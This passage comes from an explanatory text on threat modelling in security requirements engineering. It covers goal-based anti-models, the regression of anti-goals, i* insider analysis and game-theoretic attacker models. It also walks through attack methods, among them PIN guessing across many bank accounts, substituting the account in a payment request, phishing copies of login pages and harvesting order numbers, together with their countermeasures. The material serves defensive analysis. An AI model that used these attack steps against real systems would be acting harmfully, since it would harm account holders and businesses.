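Some banks did not close this gap after 2000. Gutmann (2008), in *The wisdom of the ill informed*, wrote that Kjell Hole and colleagues had carried out this exact attack against the Norwegian banking system. Gutmann was replying to a member of a cryptography mailing list who had argued that the attack could be prevented and had been.

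### What the thief can see and do

Steps 5 and 6 turn the anti-requirements into a description of the thief's position. Van Lamsweerde leaves these steps out of the bank example for lack of space, but dos Santos's account of the real attack supplies much of the information needed for them.

In the account search, the thief controls the account number and PIN entered at each login, the order and timing of the attempts, and the computers that send them. The thief monitors the bank's replies. Everything else, including the login software and the customers' choice of PINs, belongs to the anti-environment, which the thief can use but not control.

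The thief cannot directly monitor whether a PIN matches an account, because only the bank's software has access to that information. KAOS has a standard refinement pattern for this problem, the same one that gave the aircraft's autopilot a wheel sensor. Van Lamsweerde also applies it to the automatic handbrake, whose software cannot directly monitor that the motor is speeding up. The software reads a variable that reports the motor's state instead, on the assumption that the two always agree. Applied to the thief, the pattern gives

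Matching(PIN, Number) ⇔ the bank accepts the login

The thief acts on the bank's reply and relies on the software to make it accurate. The bank needs this accuracy too, since it must let in customers with the right PIN and keep everyone else out.

The thief also has to know which account numbers exist. Attempts on numbers that belong to nobody are wasted, so the 63% applies to 10,000 real accounts. This is where the anti-goal of knowing how account numbers are structured becomes important. Dos Santos describes several methods:

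- Some login pages gave one reply for a wrong PIN and a different one for a nonexistent account, so a thief could compile a list of valid accounts.
- Some banks used digits from the customer's charge card as the login name. Such card numbers have to pass a publicly known arithmetical check, which lets the thief discard many invalid numbers without contacting the bank.
- Where a bank used the account numbers themselves, valid numbers often lay close together, so the thief could simply try them in sequence.

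Step 6 matches these actions to capabilities. Van Lamsweerde's list of capabilities includes "blind" searching, such as trying every number in sequence, and "intelligent" searching, such as using the arithmetical check to skip impossible numbers. The anti-requirement "if the number does not match, check another" becomes an operation that the thief repeats whenever the bank rejects a login. A short program can do this, so the anti-requirement is realistic even for a thief working alone.

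### Using the system's goals against it

In the bank derivation, the anti-goal is regressed through domain properties, which are facts about accounts and PINs. This finds ways to exploit the environment. Van Lamsweerde also uses the same procedure to regress anti-goals through the goals of the system model, which finds ways to exploit what the software is supposed to do.

It works because a requirement is also a promise about the software's behaviour. If the software must make T true whenever C is true, an attacker who wants T only has to bring about C. In the online exam, the requirement R only forbade certificates for scores below 60%. Suppose that the examiners add a second requirement, so that every candidate who passes is sure to get a certificate:

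R2: Score ≥ 60% ⇒ Certified

The buyer's anti-goal is Certified ∧ ¬Competent. Regressing it through R2 replaces "Certified" with "Score ≥ 60%" and gives

Score ≥ 60% ∧ ¬Competent

The software will issue the certificate, so the buyer now only has to get the score. The better the software meets R2, the more reliable the attack becomes.

Van Lamsweerde reports that this kind of regression exposed a man-in-the-middle attack on the online shop with a separate payment service. In such an attack, someone secretly intercepts or alters messages between two parties. The regression started from the anti-goal that the shop sends an item nobody pays for, and worked through the system's goals and domain properties. The attack maliciously used the system's own services.

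The 2004 paper reports only this result, but an invented version shows how such a derivation could go. Suppose that the shop and the payment service have these requirements:

- The shop sends an item when the payment service confirms the payment for the order.
- The payment service confirms a payment when it has carried out the transfer described in the payment request.

Regressing "the shop sends the item and the seller is not paid" through the shop's requirement gives "the payment service confirms the payment and the seller is not paid". Regressing this through the payment service's requirement gives "the payment service carries out the requested transfer and the seller is not paid". A dishonest buyer can achieve this if the shop sends the payment request through the buyer's browser. The buyer replaces the seller's account number in the request with the number of another account the buyer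 owns. The payment service makes the transfer and confirms it, and the shop sends the item. Both programs have met their requirements. The vulnerability is that the shop does not check who received the money.

An analyst who looked only for faulty software would miss this attack, because neither program violates its own specification. An analyst who used only regression through domain properties would probably miss it too, unless they had listed the two programs' behaviour among those properties.

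Van Lamsweerde's 2007 paper extends the technique to expectations. For example, a bank expects customers to enter their PIN on its login page, since otherwise they could not log in. Regressing the thief's anti-goal through this expectation suggests a copy of the login page that sends the PIN to the thief. If customers cannot tell the copy from the original, they will enter their PIN there, as the bank expects them to do on the real page.

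This use of the system model assumes that the attacker knows what is in it. Van Lamsweerde makes the assumption explicit by defining a Most Knowledgeable Attacker, who knows the system's goals, its operations and all the domain properties the analysts used. He borrowed the idea from research on cryptographic protocols, which assumes the most powerful attacker possible. Real attackers usually know less, so the analyst may spend time on attacks that nobody would discover. But the assumption simplifies the model, because the analyst need not describe how an attacker learns about the system by probing it.

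### Countermeasures and new goals

Once the analyst has found the anti-requirements and vulnerabilities, the next task is to choose defences. Most of the general ways of resolving obstacles also work for anti-goals: choosing a different refinement, giving a goal to a different agent, weakening the goal, restoring it after a failure, preventing the anti-goal or limiting its effects. Van Lamsweerde adds three that are specific to security:

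- Protect the vulnerability: make the vulnerable condition unmonitorable by the attacker.
- Defuse the threat: make the condition in the anti-requirement uncontrollable by the attacker.
- Avoid the vulnerability: add a goal that the vulnerable condition never occurs.

Designers choose among them according to how likely and serious the threat is, and to the system's other goals, such as ease of use. They can also leave less serious threats to intrusion detection software, which looks for attacks while the system is running.

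The countermeasure the analyst chooses becomes a new security goal in the system model. The analyst has to refine this goal into requirements and expectations, and may then have to build a new anti-model for it, because an attacker can try to defeat it too. The defences against the account search show why this is necessary.

#### Making the vulnerability unmonitorable

The bank cannot hide from customers whether their login has succeeded, but it can hide which account numbers exist by giving the same reply to a wrong PIN and a nonexistent account. This adds the goal that an outsider can never tell the two cases apart. In the next round, the analyst negates that goal and looks for other signs of a valid account. For example, the arithmetic check on card numbers still works because the thief can apply it without the bank's help.

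The bank could also delay its replies. Dos Santos points out, however, that if it delays only rejections, an attacker monitoring the replies does not have to wait for them. An acceptance normally arrives within a certain time, so once that time has passed, the attacker can treat the silence as a rejection and go on to the next account. Delaying acceptances as well removes this signal, but customers may then think the system is faulty or badly designed.

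#### Making the anti-requirement uncontrollable

The thief needs to be able to send thousands of login attempts. The bank can restrict this by counting failed logins from each internet address and blocking the address after a certain number within a given period. Dos Santos discusses this defence and gives several reasons why it is difficult to get right:

- Many customers may share one address because their connections go through the same proxy server, and a few honest mistakes could then block all of them.
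- An attacker could cause failures deliberately to stop other people at the same address from logging in.
- An attacker with enough addresses can avoid the block altogether.

The number of addresses the attacker needs depends on the limit. If the bank allowed three failures per address per hour, for example, 10,000 attempts would take about 139 days from a single address but less than a day and a half from 100. The bank's new goal, that no one can make thousands of attempts, therefore depends on the further expectation that attackers do not have many addresses, which the bank cannot enforce.

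#### Avoiding the vulnerability

Van Lamsweerde chooses this countermeasure for the bank because the vulnerabilities are so serious. It produces two goals:

- Avoid repeated checks of PINs against one account number.
- Avoid repeated checks of account numbers against one PIN.

The familiar limit of three attempts per account achieves the goal about account numbers. The goal about PINs is harder to achieve, and van Lamsweerde does not refine it further. If the bank also counted failures for each PIN and blocked a PIN after three, it would lock out every customer with that PIN. At a bank with a million customers and random four-digit PINs, that is about 100 people.

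Even a perfect counter of this kind would not stop the thief, who can change PINs. If PINs are random, every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success whichever four digits the thief enters, so a thief who tries a different PIN on each of 10,000 accounts still has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Reusing one PIN helps the thief only if some PINs are more popular than others. A thief who changes both the account and the PIN each time can succeed without violating either of the bank's new goals. An analyst who accepted the two goals without another round of analysis could miss this attack. To stop it, the bank has to limit wrong guesses across all accounts together, or make each guess less likely to succeed, for example by requiring longer PINs or a second form of identification.

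The limit of three attempts also lets anyone who knows a customer's account number lock the customer out by entering three wrong PINs. This violates the availability goal that authorised customers can use their accounts when they need to, so the analyst negates that goal and asks again who could benefit. This may be someone with no interest in the customer's money, such as a blackmailer who threatens to lock out thousands of customers unless the bank pays. The bank could end each lockout automatically after an hour, but a thief could then resume guessing PINs every hour. Van Lamsweerde left open when this cycle of attacks and countermeasures ends.

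## How well anti-models find attacks

Most of the evidence on anti-models comes from researchers applying their own method to one system at a time. It shows that anti-models can reveal real attacks, but provides little information about how many they miss.

### The case studies of 2004

By 2004, van Lamsweerde's ordinary goal-modelling method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects, but anti-models had been used in only four case studies. These were the web bank, a smartcard payment system popular in Belgium, a website for tracking CD orders, and the online shop with a separate payment service. In his acknowledgements, van Lamsweerde thanks Renaud De Landtsheer for trying the method on Tower Records, the CD company, and David Janssens for trying it on PayPal.

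The Tower Records study started from the goal that order information stays confidential and found two weaknesses. Anyone who submitted a valid order number could read the order, and the numbers were guessable. The order number also appeared in the web address of the tracking page. The paper omits the steps in between, but they are easy to reconstruct. The negated goal is that an unauthorised person knows the details of an order. Submitting a valid order number achieves this, so the attacker's next anti-goal is to have one. A customer who sees 50312 in the address of their own order page can try to guess another valid number, such as 50311.

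Attackers had already used both weaknesses against the company, just as the account search had already worked against a bank. An analyst reconstructing a known attack can choose the domain properties that lead to it. The bank derivation depends on D2, the domain property behind the account search, but most people would think first of searching for a PIN. Van Lamsweerde's reason for D2, that the matching relation between PINs and account numbers is symmetric, does not need hindsight. An analyst who always tried such relations in both directions could have found the account search without having heard of it.

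The man-in-the-middle attack found in the PayPal study may have been new, since van Lamsweerde does not describe it as already known. The study also suggested that anti-models should distinguish vulnerabilities that are critical to the attacker from less important ones. He reports no result for the Belgian smartcard system. None of the four studies counted the attacks that the anti-model missed or compared the anti-model with another method.

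### Five patterns from three attack stories

Li and colleagues wanted to give analysts more guidance than asking "how?" and "why?" about each anti-goal. From a book by the former hacker Kevin Mitnick, they chose three stories of attacks that had several steps, used a wide range of techniques and included the attackers' reasons. In one, two attackers try to win a prize by defeating a security product that checks both a user's password and which terminal the user is at. To get past the terminal check, they need access to the server that controls it, which is behind a lock and a guard. They chat with the guard, pick the lock and connect the server to a public terminal.

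Li and colleagues described each anti-goal by its threat (such as disclosing or tampering), the asset under threat, the component the attacker exploits, and the time of the attack. They then looked at which of these four attributes differed between an anti-goal and its subgoals. They found 25 refinements in the stories and grouped them into five patterns. In the table, the first four examples are based on their later test case and the last is invented.

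| Pattern | Refinements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-based: find a threat to the exploited component that leads to the original threat | 10 | To read card data on a server, get access to the server |
| Target-based: choose a component to exploit | 7 | To steal a shop's card data, go through the shop's server |
| Protection-based: defeat whatever protects the component | 4 | To get access to the server, defeat its access control |
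| Asset-based: concentrate on part of the asset | 2 | From a chain's card data, steal one shop's |
| Interval-based: concentrate on part of the time | 2 | Attack the shop after closing time |

The analyst applies the patterns in a fixed order, starting with the time and the asset. An exploited component or a protection then becomes a new asset, and the analyst repeats the steps until no new assets appear. Because the model can grow very large, the analyst prunes it along the way, for example by dropping components whose risk is below a chosen threshold.

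Two of the five patterns are based on only two refinements each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other sources might give different patterns, and that another person might interpret the same stories differently. Their choice of stories may also favour attacks that sound well planned, because a narrator who explains the reason for every step probably makes the attack seem tidier than it was.

### A test on credit-card theft

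Li and colleagues tested the patterns on a credit-card theft described in a different book, by Ed Skoudis. The victim is a retailer with more than 200 shops. In each shop, the tills connect wirelessly to a local network, and a server processes card payments and forwards them to the company's central database.

One author took five hours to build the anti-model, which had 46 anti-goals and 48 refinements. One branch leads from the card data to a shop's server, then to a till, and then to the shop itself, which the thief has to enter. The AND- and OR-refinements together imply 11 attack scenarios. Six are in the book, where two succeeded and four failed, and the other five are new. Every action the book describes matched an anti-goal at the bottom of the tree.

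The test shows that someone who knows the method well can produce a detailed attack model in less than a day, and that the model can cover attacks people actually tried. It gives only a rough idea of how often the method misses an attack. Suppose a method finds 80% of attacks, independently of one another. It would find all six in a test like this with probability

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

so a perfect score is quite compatible with missing one attack in five. The six scenarios are not independent either, because they share steps such as reaching the shop's server, which makes the evidence weaker still.

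The analyst also worked from the book's description of the theft, so knowledge of the real attack could have influenced the model. Matches were fairly easy to get as well, since an anti-goal such as "get access to the shop's network" covers many actions.

The five additional scenarios are new in that the book does not mention them, but some could be unrealisable. Li and colleagues write that a scenario is unrealisable if no concrete attack technique can achieve one of its lowest anti-goals. They leave that check to a later stage of their method, which this test did not reach.

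Even the number of scenarios depends on the analyst's judgement. In the credit-card model, stealing the chain's card data through its shops requires a theft from every shop, although one shop's data would be enough for many thieves. *Holistic Security Requirements Analysis*, a shorter paper by Li, Paja and colleagues, applies the asset-based pattern to data on energy consumption and lets the attacker choose between the water data and the electricity data. The same pattern thus produced an AND-refinement in one model and an OR-refinement in the other. The shorter paper also derives its refinement methods from seven attack scenarios, taken from Mitnick's and Skoudis's books. If the credit-card theft was among the seven, it was not a fully independent test.

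Li and colleagues name the single scenario and the single analyst as the main limits of their evaluation. A second analyst would be especially informative because, according to Sonderen's *A Manual for Attack Trees* (2019), building attack trees relies heavily on personal experience and the results vary a lot from one person to another. In *Holistic Security Requirements Engineering for Socio-Technical Systems* (2016), Li later applied a larger framework that includes anti-goal refinement to a smart electricity grid and a medical emergency service. These studies were meant to validate the whole framework, so they provide less evidence about the anti-goals.

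### Experiments on related notations

No controlled trial of anti-models appears to have been published. The closest substitute is a master's thesis, *Comparison of i\*-based and Use Case-based Security Modelling Initiatives* (2012), in which 50 students used both misuse cases and Secure Tropos, another goal-based method for security requirements. The number of threats they found did not differ significantly between the methods, though the number of mitigations did. The results also varied by system, with students finding more threats and mitigations in an online shopping case, which is another reason not to judge a method by a single case.

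Researchers have studied attack trees more thoroughly. Opdahl and Sindre (2009), in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, ran two experiments with students, who found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases but had similar opinions of the two. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. They report that the results confirmed the advantage of attack trees, but Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that the difference among practitioners was not statistically significant. The practitioners found more threats from the early stages of development with misuse cases, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using both.

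Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2013) compared a visual method, CORAS, with a textual one, SREP, in *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods*. In a randomised design, 28 master's students worked in groups on four tasks, using both methods. The visual method was more effective for finding threats, and the textual one was slightly more effective for finding security requirements. The students preferred the visual method. Later experiments found no difference in effectiveness between visual and textual methods of this kind, although participants still preferred the visual ones.

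An anti-model is a tree like an attack tree, so it is reasonable to expect that it also helps people find more threats than a story does, but this would be an argument for trees in general. The experiments do not test what an anti-model adds to an attack tree, namely the link to the system's goals, the attacker's reasons and the derivation by regression. Researchers could test these additions by having one group build attack trees and another build anti-models from the same system description, then comparing the results with a list of known attacks that neither group had seen.

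The measure would matter as well. Opdahl and Sindre counted threats, as did Labunets and colleagues, and a count gives the account search the same weight as a thief looking over a customer's shoulder. Van Lamsweerde claims that anti-models lead to subtler threats, which a method could do without producing a longer list. A count of the threats found also doesn't show how many were missed. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen recorded missed threats when they evaluated STRIDE, Microsoft's method based on six categories of threat. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) summarises the results as showing that the threats the students found were largely correct, but that they missed many others.

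Results on ease of use are harder to transfer to anti-models. Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave 102 students tasks with attack-defence trees, which add countermeasures to attack trees. The 49 students with little background in computer science used the trees about as well as the 53 computer scientists and rated them similarly. A manager could probably read the diagram of an anti-model just as easily, but building one is harder, at least with the formal techniques. Romero-Mariona, Ziv and Richardson (2008) rated 12 methods in *Security Requirements Engineering: A Survey*. They judged anti-models difficult to learn, because analysts first need to know about goals and refinement, and difficult to update, because of the temporal logic. These ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, not experimental results.

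Most of the experiments used students, which may matter less than it seems. Schiele and Gadyatskaya read the practitioner study as evidence that students can stand in for practitioners in this kind of research. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, which tested a diagram of an event's causes and consequences, students as a group did about as well as security experts. But that case was well defined and familiar, and for most people regressing an anti-goal through temporal logic is neither well defined nor familiar.

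### When to stop

Van Lamsweerde's method has no rule for ending the cycle of attack and countermeasure, since every countermeasure adds another goal to negate. Li and colleagues stop refining when no new assets appear, but this rule applies to one anti-model with a fixed set of defences. If the designers add a defence, the attacker has something new to defeat and the analysis can start again.

A partial reply is that designers already weigh the severity and likelihood of threats when they choose countermeasures. They can therefore stop when the remaining threats are tolerable, even if some attacks are still possible.

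The bank's PINs show why this is more sensible than continuing until no attack is left. Suppose that PINs are random, and that a thief makes one attempt on each of 10,000 accounts and takes $1,000 from every account that opens. The bank's expected loss is

- $1,000 with four-digit PINs;
- $10 with six-digit PINs;
- 10 cents with eight-digit PINs.

No length reduces the loss to zero, so an analyst who insisted on zero loss would never finish. The bank can reasonably stop at six digits, because going to eight saves less than $10 per attack and gives every customer two more digits to remember.

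This calculation requires estimates of how often thieves attack and how much they take, and anti-models provide no way to work these out. For a rare attack that would do enormous damage, the decision to stop could depend almost entirely on a guess about its probability. The problem extends beyond anti-models. Mbaka and Tuma write that threat analysis in general lacks a "definition of done", and that practitioners often waste time rechecking their material in case they missed something important.

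### Attacks that nobody thought of

An anti-model contains only the attackers and domain properties that the analyst thought of. Romero-Mariona, Ziv and Richardson gave anti-models a low rating for completeness. They noted that van Lamsweerde stresses the importance of completeness but provides no explicit step or tool for checking it. Assuming a Most Knowledgeable Attacker does not solve this problem, because a real attacker may know something missing from the analyst's model.

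One reply is that the method helps analysts discover missing facts, because asking what would be sufficient for an anti-goal can reveal domain properties that nobody had written down, as it did with the two searches at the bank. Another is that analysts can use other people's knowledge. Van Lamsweerde suggests using existing classifications of attackers in the second step of his method. Li and colleagues use 19 published threat trees to refine anti-goals, then match the lowest-level anti-goals to a public catalogue that contained 463 attack patterns in 2015. Comparing every anti-goal with 463 written descriptions by hand would be impractical, so they turned the patterns into models that software can help to match. Using published knowledge makes the analysis depend less on one person's experience, but a catalogue can contain only attacks that somebody has already described.

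Analysts can also estimate how many attacks they have missed by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 attacks and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's attacks. If that analyst also found half of all the attacks, the total is about 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to overlook the same attacks, which is likely if they had the same training or used the same catalogue.

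Language models can now produce such lists in minutes. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five models generated security requirements for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. They produced 84 requirements, but many overlapped, leaving 27 distinct ones. Experts considered the requirements necessary in 98.5% of their ratings. The overlap could mean that the models found nearly everything, or that they were trained on similar texts and miss the same requirements. The experts' ratings don't help distinguish these explanations, because the experts rated only requirements the models had produced. The results also depended heavily on how completely the prompt described the system's purpose, stakeholders and architecture, so someone still has to supply these facts.

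## Insiders and self-interested agents

To build an anti-model, an analyst starts from a goal and asks who would want it to fail. In another tradition of goal modelling, the analyst starts from the people and programs already taking part in the system and asks what harm each could do. This second approach is better at finding insiders, many of whom have nothing against the system and break its goals only when they gain by it.

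### Actors that depend on each other

Eric Yu introduced the modelling language i* (pronounced "i-star") in his 1995 PhD thesis at the University of Toronto. An actor in i* can be a person, an organisation or a program. Each actor has its own goals, and actors depend on one another to achieve them. This differs from KAOS, where goals belong to the system and the analyst divides them among agents.

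Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos (2002), in *Analyzing Security Requirements As Relationships among Strategic Actors*, explain that dependence matters for security because an actor that relies on others can achieve more than it could alone, but may fail if they let it down. Their example is Napster, an early music-sharing service whose users found songs through a central list and copied them from one another. A hostile user could submit a fake list of songs, or send another user a music file containing a backdoor into the recipient's computer. The model also includes the copyright holders, on whose behalf the recording industry sued Napster. Since i* has no special notation for security, a hacker and a lawsuit can appear in the same diagram as threats to the same service.

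In an i* model of the online exam, candidates want certificates and depend on the professional body to issue them. The professional body wants people to trust its certificates, so it depends on candidates to answer without help. Employers depend on the professional body to certify only competent people. In the KAOS model, "candidates answer without help" was an expectation on the candidates, and the model included no reason for them to meet it. The i* model shows this expectation next to the candidates' goal of getting a certificate, which makes the expectation look much less safe to rely on.

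### Guilty until proven innocent

In *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting*, Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos (2003) developed this idea into a method. Their case study is Guardian Angel, a system of software agents that supports patients and their doctors. One patient, Abby Kaye, has a Guardian Angel program on her handheld computer. It works with another on a home PC and a third at the hospital, which deals with an insurer's software agent.

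The analyst presumes every actor "guilty until proven innocent" and treats each in turn as an attacker who keeps the legitimate actor's goals, capabilities and relationships. The analyst then adds a malicious aim and looks for ways the actor's normal powers could serve it. For example, Dr. Kohane can see certain patients' data because he is their family doctor. As an attacker, he could profit illegally by using the data for another purpose, without breaking into anything.

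This makes part of the analysis easier than it was for the bank thief, whose capabilities the analyst had to work out from the anti-goals. Dr. Kohane's capabilities are already in the system model because his job requires them. Defence is harder for the same reason, since the hospital cannot keep him away from his patients' records without harming their care, whereas the bank can refuse a stranger's login attempts. Liu and colleagues recommend two familiar rules: give people only the permissions their tasks need, and never let one person carry out a sensitive process alone. They also show how software can check whether a proposed access scheme follows both rules. But Dr. Kohane needs the data he would misuse, so restricting his permissions can limit how much he sells but cannot stop him from selling it.

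In the exam, the candidate is the obvious suspect, but the method also leads the analyst to consider the question writer, who has the answers before anyone else and could sell them. The invigilator could ignore cheating. The professional body could lower the standard if it earned a fee for each certificate. An analyst who started with the buyer of answers would find the question writer only by asking where the seller got the paper.

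The method's search for vulnerable points also ends once the analyst has treated every actor as a suspect and examined every dependency, at least until a new defence changes the model. Van Lamsweerde's cycle of attacks and countermeasures has no such natural end. Liu and colleagues call their search exhaustive, but, like an anti-model, it covers only what the analyst has modelled.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any actor could do some harm, so the list of suspects may be too long to be useful. Paci and colleagues' extension of SI*, a security language based on i*, can shorten this list. *Privacy-Aware Trust Negotiation* (Rios, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez, 2016) describes how the extension lets the owner of an asset record how sensitive it is, and lets actors record how far they trust each other with each permission. An analyst can then concentrate on people who have access to sensitive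 assets but are not trusted much with them.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion is a good way to search for threats. Amalio (2009) used it in a different, formal method and tested the method on two systems, one with a confidentiality property and one that relied on separation of duties. Suspicion was effective at finding threats and required no prior knowledge of possible attacks. However, as with most of the evidence on anti-models, the person who proposed the method also tested it.

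### How harm travels along dependencies

To find vulnerable points, the analyst replaces one actor in the model with its attacking version and asks, for each dependency on that actor, whether the attacker could do something the dependent actor does not want. If so, the analyst marks the dependency with the likely strength of the attack, such as "break" or "hurt", or with "unknown" if the strength is unclear.

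In the health-record example, the hospital program depends on the insurer's agent to process insurance transactions and to respect privacy. The insurer's agent could fail to process a transaction, or it could misuse the information it receives. The analyst then follows the second attack back through the model:

1. The hospital program depends on the insurer's agent for privacy.
2. The program on the home PC depends on the hospital program.
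3. The program on the handheld computer depends on the one on the home PC.
4. Abby Kaye depends on the program on her handheld computer to keep her information private.

The insurer's agent can therefore violate Abby Kaye's privacy even though she doesn't deal with it directly. An analyst who looked only at Kaye's own dependencies would see a handheld computer and might try to secure that. In another example, a user, Jerry Potter, floods a handheld program with messages, which harms the other programs that rely on it.

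Van Lamsweerde considers this tracing of vulnerabilities the strength of the approach. The tracing is not automatic, because whether harm passes from one link to the next depends on how each actor does its work. Liu and colleagues therefore also need models of the actors' internal goals and tasks. If the hospital program removed names before it sent data to the insurer, the chain might stop at the first link.

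### Software that attacks by mistake

Liu and colleagues use "attacker" for the source of any threat, including accidental ones. A software agent can be an attacker because a malicious person has taken control of it or because it malfunctions, for instance by misunderstanding a user's instructions, carrying them out improperly, or performing tasks the user did not intend. In either case, the analyst treats the program like a human attacker.

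This is much broader than the idea of an agent with an anti-goal. If the program on Abby Kaye's handheld computer misreads an instruction and sends her record to the wrong doctor, the error is only an ordinary obstacle.

The broad definition works well for tracing harm. Abby Kaye loses her privacy whether the program malfunctioned or a hacker controlled it, and the damage spreads through the same dependencies. The definition works less well for choosing a defence, because a hacker would look for a way around a measure that is enough against a fault. The analyst therefore needs to record separately whether anyone is trying to cause the harm.

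### Outsiders and missing motives

Van Lamsweerde argued that the 2003 method identifies only insiders, because its suspects are stakeholders already in the system model. He also criticised it for not modelling their malicious goals explicitly and for lacking formal techniques for building threat models.

The criticism about insiders depends partly on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Liu and colleagues accept that all the attackers they find are insiders, but argue that an analyst can include outsiders by widening the system. An internet hacker shares the internet with the victim, and a burglar shares the building. The 2002 Napster model did include an outsider, who floods an internet provider with emails. But the method can find such attackers only if the analyst has already thought to include the internet or the building. The bank thief would count as an "insider" only after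 somebody had added the public login page and the people who can reach it. An analyst who starts from the threatened goal, as van Lamsweerde does, is less likely to leave them out.

The criticism about motives is fair, though slightly overstated. The 2003 method explicitly includes a step for identifying malicious intentions, and Dr. Kohane's goal of illegal profit appears in the example, but the method does not refine such goals systematically. Elahi and Yu (2007), in *A Goal Oriented Approach for Modeling and Analyzing Security Trade-Offs*, reworked the Guardian Angel case and similarly found that the earlier models did not capture the goals and intentions behind the attacks. They added those goals because the right defence depends on them. For example, a lock that discourages a curious child may not be enough against a professional hacker.

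### Conflicts to balance and threats to counter

When every actor has its own goals, some of those goals will clash. Elahi and Yu distinguish conflicts between stakeholders from threats, which they regard as the goals of malicious actors. The designer has to balance the conflicts, which are usually unavoidable, and counter the threats.

In Elahi and Yu's password example, an employee wants to use a computer remotely, and an attacker wants to intercept the password as it crosses the network. If employees use the password only at the machine, the attacker has nothing to intercept, but employees lose their remote access. The employees' wish to work remotely counts against this defence, but the attacker's wish to read passwords does not. Elahi and Yu therefore evaluate each defence by its effect on all the legitimate goals as well as on the attack. In the reworked Guardian Angel model, password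 checks fully satisfied the privacy goal and partly satisfied confidentiality, but somewhat reduced performance.

The exam shows that the line between conflict and threat can be hard to draw, because candidates' wish to pass with less work can lead to either. Candidates would like a shorter syllabus and employers would like a longer one, which is a conflict that the professional body can try to resolve through compromise. If candidates buy answers, that is a threat, and no compromise that allowed it would be acceptable.

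Elahi and Yu define a security threat as malicious behaviour that interferes with other actors' goals, but they don't say what makes behaviour malicious. The buyer of exam answers counts as malicious in everyday language, but when choosing a defence it is more useful to know whether the buyer wants the exam to fail or merely doesn't mind if it does. Game theory offers several ways to make this distinction precise.

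### Indifference, spite and harm

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification. Traditionally, the program must meet its specification however its environment behaves, even if every other agent is trying to make it fail. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) point out that other agents often have their own objectives, which a designer can take advantage of.

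One example involves two computers that share files. Each wants to download again and again but has no reason to upload. If the second computer is hostile, no program for the first can guarantee its downloads, because the second may never upload. But suppose the first computer uploads once and then copies whatever the second did in the previous step. The second can then keep downloading only if it also keeps uploading, which gives the first computer its downloads too.

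In general, the system has an objective φ₀ and the other agents have objectives φ₁ to φₙ. Rational synthesis looks for a strategy for each of them such that

1. if everyone follows their strategy, the result satisfies φ₀;
2. once the system's strategy is fixed, no other agent has an incentive to depart from its own.

One way to make the second condition exact is to require a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) states a stronger aim for rational synthesis: the system must meet its specification against any behaviour that the agents' goals could lead to. The difference matters when an agent has two equally good options and only one lets the system meet its specification.

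A player in a Nash equilibrium does not care what the other players get. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, study a less pleasant kind of player, who maximises their own payoff first and then minimises the opponent's. If v₁ is player 1's payoff and v₂ is player 2's, player 1 prefers the outcome (v₁′, v₂′) to (v₁, v₂) exactly when

v₁′ > v₁, or v₁′ = v₁ and v₂′ < v₂

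In one of their games, player 1 can either end the game immediately, so that nobody wins, or let player 2 choose between an ending in which both win and one in which only player 2 wins. Player 2 wins either way, so a merely selfish player 2 has no reason to prefer one ending to the other. A player 2 who is also spiteful chooses to win alone. Player 1 then cannot win and, being equally spiteful, ends the game immediately, so both lose even though both could have won.

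A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can hurt the other by deviating unless it also hurts itself. Chatterjee and colleagues describe it as an enforceable contract.

Neither kind of player would give up any of their own payoff to do harm. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, include agents who might. They designed a backup service whose members store each other's data, and divided the members' computers, or nodes, into three classes:

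- Altruistic nodes follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them.
- Rational nodes break the rules if and only if this increases their net benefit, after costs such as storage and the threat of fines. In a tie they follow the rules.
- Byzantine nodes may do anything, for any reason. They may be broken, or their owners may value harm to the service for its own sake.

Aiyer and colleagues put malfunctions and malice together in the Byzantine class, much as Liu and colleagues do with attackers. Aiyer and colleagues can do this because they limit the number of Byzantine nodes to at most (n − 2)/3 out of n, which is 166 in a dormitory of 500 students. They set no such limit on rational nodes, since every student may be tempted to save disk space. The service therefore has to make cooperation worthwhile for rational nodes and survive the Byzantine ones.

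These ideas can be combined into a definition for goal models. Let G be a goal of the system, and let u be everything an agent cares about apart from whether G fails, such as money, effort and punishment. The agent's total utility is

U = u + h · [G fails]

where [G fails] is 1 if the goal fails and 0 if it holds. A self-interested agent has h = 0 and breaks G only when this increases u. A malicious agent has h > 0 and would accept some loss to make G fail. The spiteful players of Chatterjee and colleagues are a borderline case, with an h too small to outweigh any difference in u.

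By this definition, many attackers are self-interested. Van Lamsweerde calls all attackers malicious agents, but his bank thief wants money and would presumably stop if theft no longer paid. Self-interested attackers can still have anti-goals, as the thief does. Insiders can be malicious, like a dismissed employee who deletes the company's records out of revenge, or self-interested, like Dr. Kohane, who sells data for profit.

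### When cheating pays

The difference shows up in what a penalty can achieve. Suppose that a pass in the exam is worth 10 to a candidate and that studying costs 6 in time and effort. A candidate who studies is sure to pass. Cheating costs nothing in itself, but the examiners catch 30% of cheaters, who get no certificate and pay a penalty F. The expected payoffs are

Study: 10 − 6 = 4

Cheat: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × F = 7 − 0.3F

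A self-interested candidate cheats when the penalty F is below 10, because cheating is then worth more than studying (7 − 0.3F > 4). A penalty of 11 reduces the value of cheating from 7 to 3.7, so the candidate studies.

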